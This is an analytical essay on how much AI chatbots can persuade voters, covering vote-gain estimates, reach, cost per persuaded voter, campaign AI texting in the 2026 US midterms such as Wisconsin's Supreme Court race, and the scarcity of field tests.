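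Other assumptions change the total a lot. If 10% of voters talked to the bot, the gain would be 10,000 votes before any of the effect faded. If the candidates were less familiar and the bot moved people five points, as in Canada and Poland, 100,000 conversations would gain 5,000 votes. Waiting until the last weekend would leave less time for the effect to fade, but the campaign would miss everyone who had voted early or by post.

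A rival with the same tools would cancel much of this gain. If the other side's bot is equally persuasive and holds half as many conversations, the net gain halves to 1,000 votes, and if it holds as many, the net gain is zero. But the two bots might not be equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots had larger effects when they argued for a policy than when they argued against one. Supporting the policy was the Democratic position in each case, but they tested only two policies, so the difference could reflect the policies themselves.

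### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Most research on AI persuasion measures the effect on someone who talks with the AI. In December 2025, the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argued that this focus is a mistake. A message's total impact is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches, and reach varies far more than effect per person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

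AI chatbots differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive setup that researchers could estimate would move people about 16 points, less than twice as far as a typical conversation in that study. Reach differs by a factor of thousands. A chatbot in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race drew replies from about 10,000 people, while more than 20 million American adults used some chatbot for information about that year's elections.

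Reach alone does not determine how many votes a campaign wins. "Exposure" covers everything from scrolling past an advert to arguing with a bot for a quarter of an hour. An advert that reaches a hundred times as many people as the bot, but has a hundredth of the effect on each, wins no more votes than the bot. Campaigns also have to pay for reach. With a fixed budget, a bot that is twice as persuasive is worth as much as one that reaches twice as many people, and it may be cheaper to obtain. The argument that reach is what matters is strongest as a warning against predicting an election from an experiment in which everyone received the message.

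### Paid participants are a captive audience

People in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid to finish, but a voter can ignore a campaign's text. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that campaigns would struggle to get people to talk to a chatbot outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, writing that the conditions in which their AI was most persuasive, with conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that platforms may keep persuasive bots out by requiring users to verify their identity.

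In their study of the cost of persuasion, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Judging by the transcripts, people from Prolific, the survey platform, also appeared more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. If so, survey results overstate how much a chatbot can persuade ordinary voters, even those who reply.

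The experiments could also underestimate the effect. People who ask a campaign's bot a question without being paid may be unusually curious about the race and open to an answer. The experiments didn't test this because none of them recruited people that way.

### Could texting and everyday chatbots supply the reach?

AI texting lets campaigns contact nearly everyone cheaply. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). At those rates, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients have a conversation about as long as those in the experiments.

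Santalucia's totals fall within that range. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. At that rate, a campaign that texted all 5 million voters in the example once could expect closer to 50,000 conversations than 100,000.

About half of American adults already use ordinary chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. But only 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to another Pew survey cited in Bode and Groome (2026), *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. The 21% in the AP-NORC poll included people who only planned to use one that way.

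Even 8% is a large audience by campaign standards. If 8% of the 5 million voters consulted chatbots that all leaned the same way, a shift of half a percentage point among them would produce the 2,000 votes in the example. But most of the political questions people ask give chatbots little opportunity to persuade. Jonathan Nagler of New York University analysed conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements about whom to support.

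Campaigns can't instruct these chatbots, but they can try to influence the sources the chatbots use. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes what practitioners found when they monitored chatbots' answers about California's race for governor. The organisation invests in campaign technology, so it has an interest in making the tools sound important. The practitioners found that the chatbots frequently cited local nonprofit newsrooms and public Facebook posts. The chatbots also constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates tracked had submitted a statement. A candidate could fix that omission in an afternoon, and every voter who later asked about the race might get a fuller answer. Nobody has measured how many votes this would gain.

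### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional video adverts. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives $48 to $75 for chatbots. The comparison with video adverts depends almost entirely on one assumption.

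In Chen and colleagues' five-week experiment, the chatbot and a human video each had a lasting effect of about five percentage points on support for an immigration policy. The researchers expected adverts to do much less in real life, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would survive in a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduced the effect to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand views, or five cents per view, the adverts would cost $100 per person persuaded ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

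They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full five-point effect, then tried three ways of finding people to talk to it. The last column of the table shows what each cost would be if every method, including the chatbot, kept 14% of its survey effect.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
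| Meta advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 | $530 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $380 |
| Paid survey panel (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 | $340 |

Using the experts' median, adverts would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper than the chatbot. Cutting both effects equally probably understates the chatbot's relative effect, because someone who types replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But adverts at $7 would still be much cheaper if the chatbot kept its whole effect. The $7 figure seems too low for a general election, where ordinary campaign contact achieves little, so the true comparison is very uncertain and the published figures do not establish that chatbots are cheaper.

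Also, the "persuaded voters" are people who came to support lower college fees for illegal immigrants, not people who changed their vote. If a chatbot shifted support for a presidential candidate by two points and a third of that effect lasted, its cost would rise to between $360 and $550 per vote, even without adjusting for the difference between a survey and real life. That is well above the $200 per net vote that Hewitt and colleagues used for television.

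More persuasive models should reduce the cost somewhat. The chatbots in the first study were about as persuasive as the human videos, but newer ones were about 50% more persuasive than a video in later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. If the newer chatbots cost the same to run, the cost would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49. Cheaper AI would make almost no difference, because running the model costs only around five cents per conversation and nearly all the money goes on finding people to talk to. Finding them by text may not be much cheaper. At an assumed four cents per text and a reply rate of 0.9%, each conversation would cost about $4.40.

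The researchers concluded that adverts were much easier to scale than conversations. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, and talking to all of them would persuade 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, which is almost the same number per person who sees the advert. That similarity again depends on adverts keeping only 1% of their effect. The response to the Meta invitation may also have been unusually high, because a university placed it.

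### How campaigns used chatbots in 2026

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms mostly used conversational AI through text messages. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin texts, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. It worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than a hundred in 2026. By July, it had about half that many.

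Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict data centres, but his campaign still used chatbots to text voters. He described the chatbots as another way to make people feel heard.

Campaigns buy AI tools for more than persuasion. Convos also shows them which questions and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026). A campaign could use that information to choose the subject of its next advert, which would reach many more people than the conversations did. AI may also make older methods cheaper. According to Higher Ground Labs, two engineers on one congressional campaign built a system that placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call.

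The best-documented case is the texting for Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race of April 2026. The messages invited people to ask about Taylor's record. Defend Our Courts, the group that hired Convos, had identified the more than 1.1 million recipients as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The reply rate of about 0.9% was the same as for Chen and colleagues' paid invitation on Meta.

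If the bot moved those who replied by two points, it gained about 200 votes. Voters are easier to sway on less familiar candidates, so five points, or about 500 votes, might be a better guess. Both figures assume that every reply became a real conversation. The bot may also have been less persuasive than those in the experiments. Tom Carroll, who co-founded Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the bot relied only on material from Defend Our Courts, so it could not search for facts to answer a particular voter's objection.

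Some people in the industry think the method will backfire. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to talk to voters is unethical, and that disclosing it helps but defeats the purpose of personal texting. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries that people will trick a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. A single screenshot of such a message could lose the candidate more votes than thousands of conversations gain. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The evidence about labels suggests that disclosure alone should not make the bots much less persuasive to people who reply, though it might put some people off replying.

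### Field tests are still scarce

The closest thing to a field test of automated persuasion concerns prejudice rather than votes. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce on social media an experiment in which canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people. Their program detected what a person was talking about and replied with prewritten information or stories about other people's experiences. Unlike an LLM, it did not compose its own arguments.

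The researchers found a positive and significant effect after adjusting for people's characteristics and for who dropped out. But dropout differed substantially between the groups, so they also calculated a range of possible effects under different assumptions about the missing people, and that range includes zero. The result is encouraging for automated canvassing but doesn't establish that it works, and it provides little evidence about candidates.

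Testing AI texts in an election is difficult because so few people reply. Suppose half of the people on a campaign's list usually vote, and its bot raises turnout by two points among the 1% who reply. If the campaign compares everyone it texted with everyone it didn't, the average effect is 0.02 points. To detect that under the same standards as the earlier sample-size table, the campaign would need almost 200 million people, more than voted in the 2024 presidential election. The 2018 texting experiment that Northeastern University describes, the largest of its kind to be published, enrolled only about 7.1 million.

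Kalla and Broockman's door-to-door canvassing studies used a much better design, which the campaign could adapt to texting. It could text everyone, wait for replies, and then randomly assign each person who replied to either the persuasive bot or one that discusses something neutral. The comparison would then include only people who were willing to talk, and 19,600 of them would be enough. At Wisconsin's reply rate, reaching that number would take about 2.2 million texts, twice as many as Defend Our Courts sent. Records of who voted would show whether the bot affected turnout. To learn whether it changed anyone's choice of candidate, the campaign would also have to survey the people who replied, and many would not answer. No campaign appears to have published such a test.

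### Has AI persuasion decided an election?

Nobody has credibly attributed an election result to AI persuasion. Doing so would require a reliable estimate of how many votes the AI gained, and that number would have to exceed the winning margin. The Wisconsin race meets neither condition. Nobody measured the bot's effect, and even if all of the roughly 10,000 people who replied had switched to Taylor from the other candidate, the lead would have grown by only about 20,000 votes in a race that Wisconsin Public Radio called lopsided.

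Early accounts of the midterms also suggest that AI did little to persuade voters. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in adverts. James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations). He might have won by more without them, so his win doesn't show that they had no effect. Evidence about adverts also may not apply to conversations, where LLMs have been most persuasive in experiments.

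AI did matter in the 2026 midterms as a voting issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, while well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.
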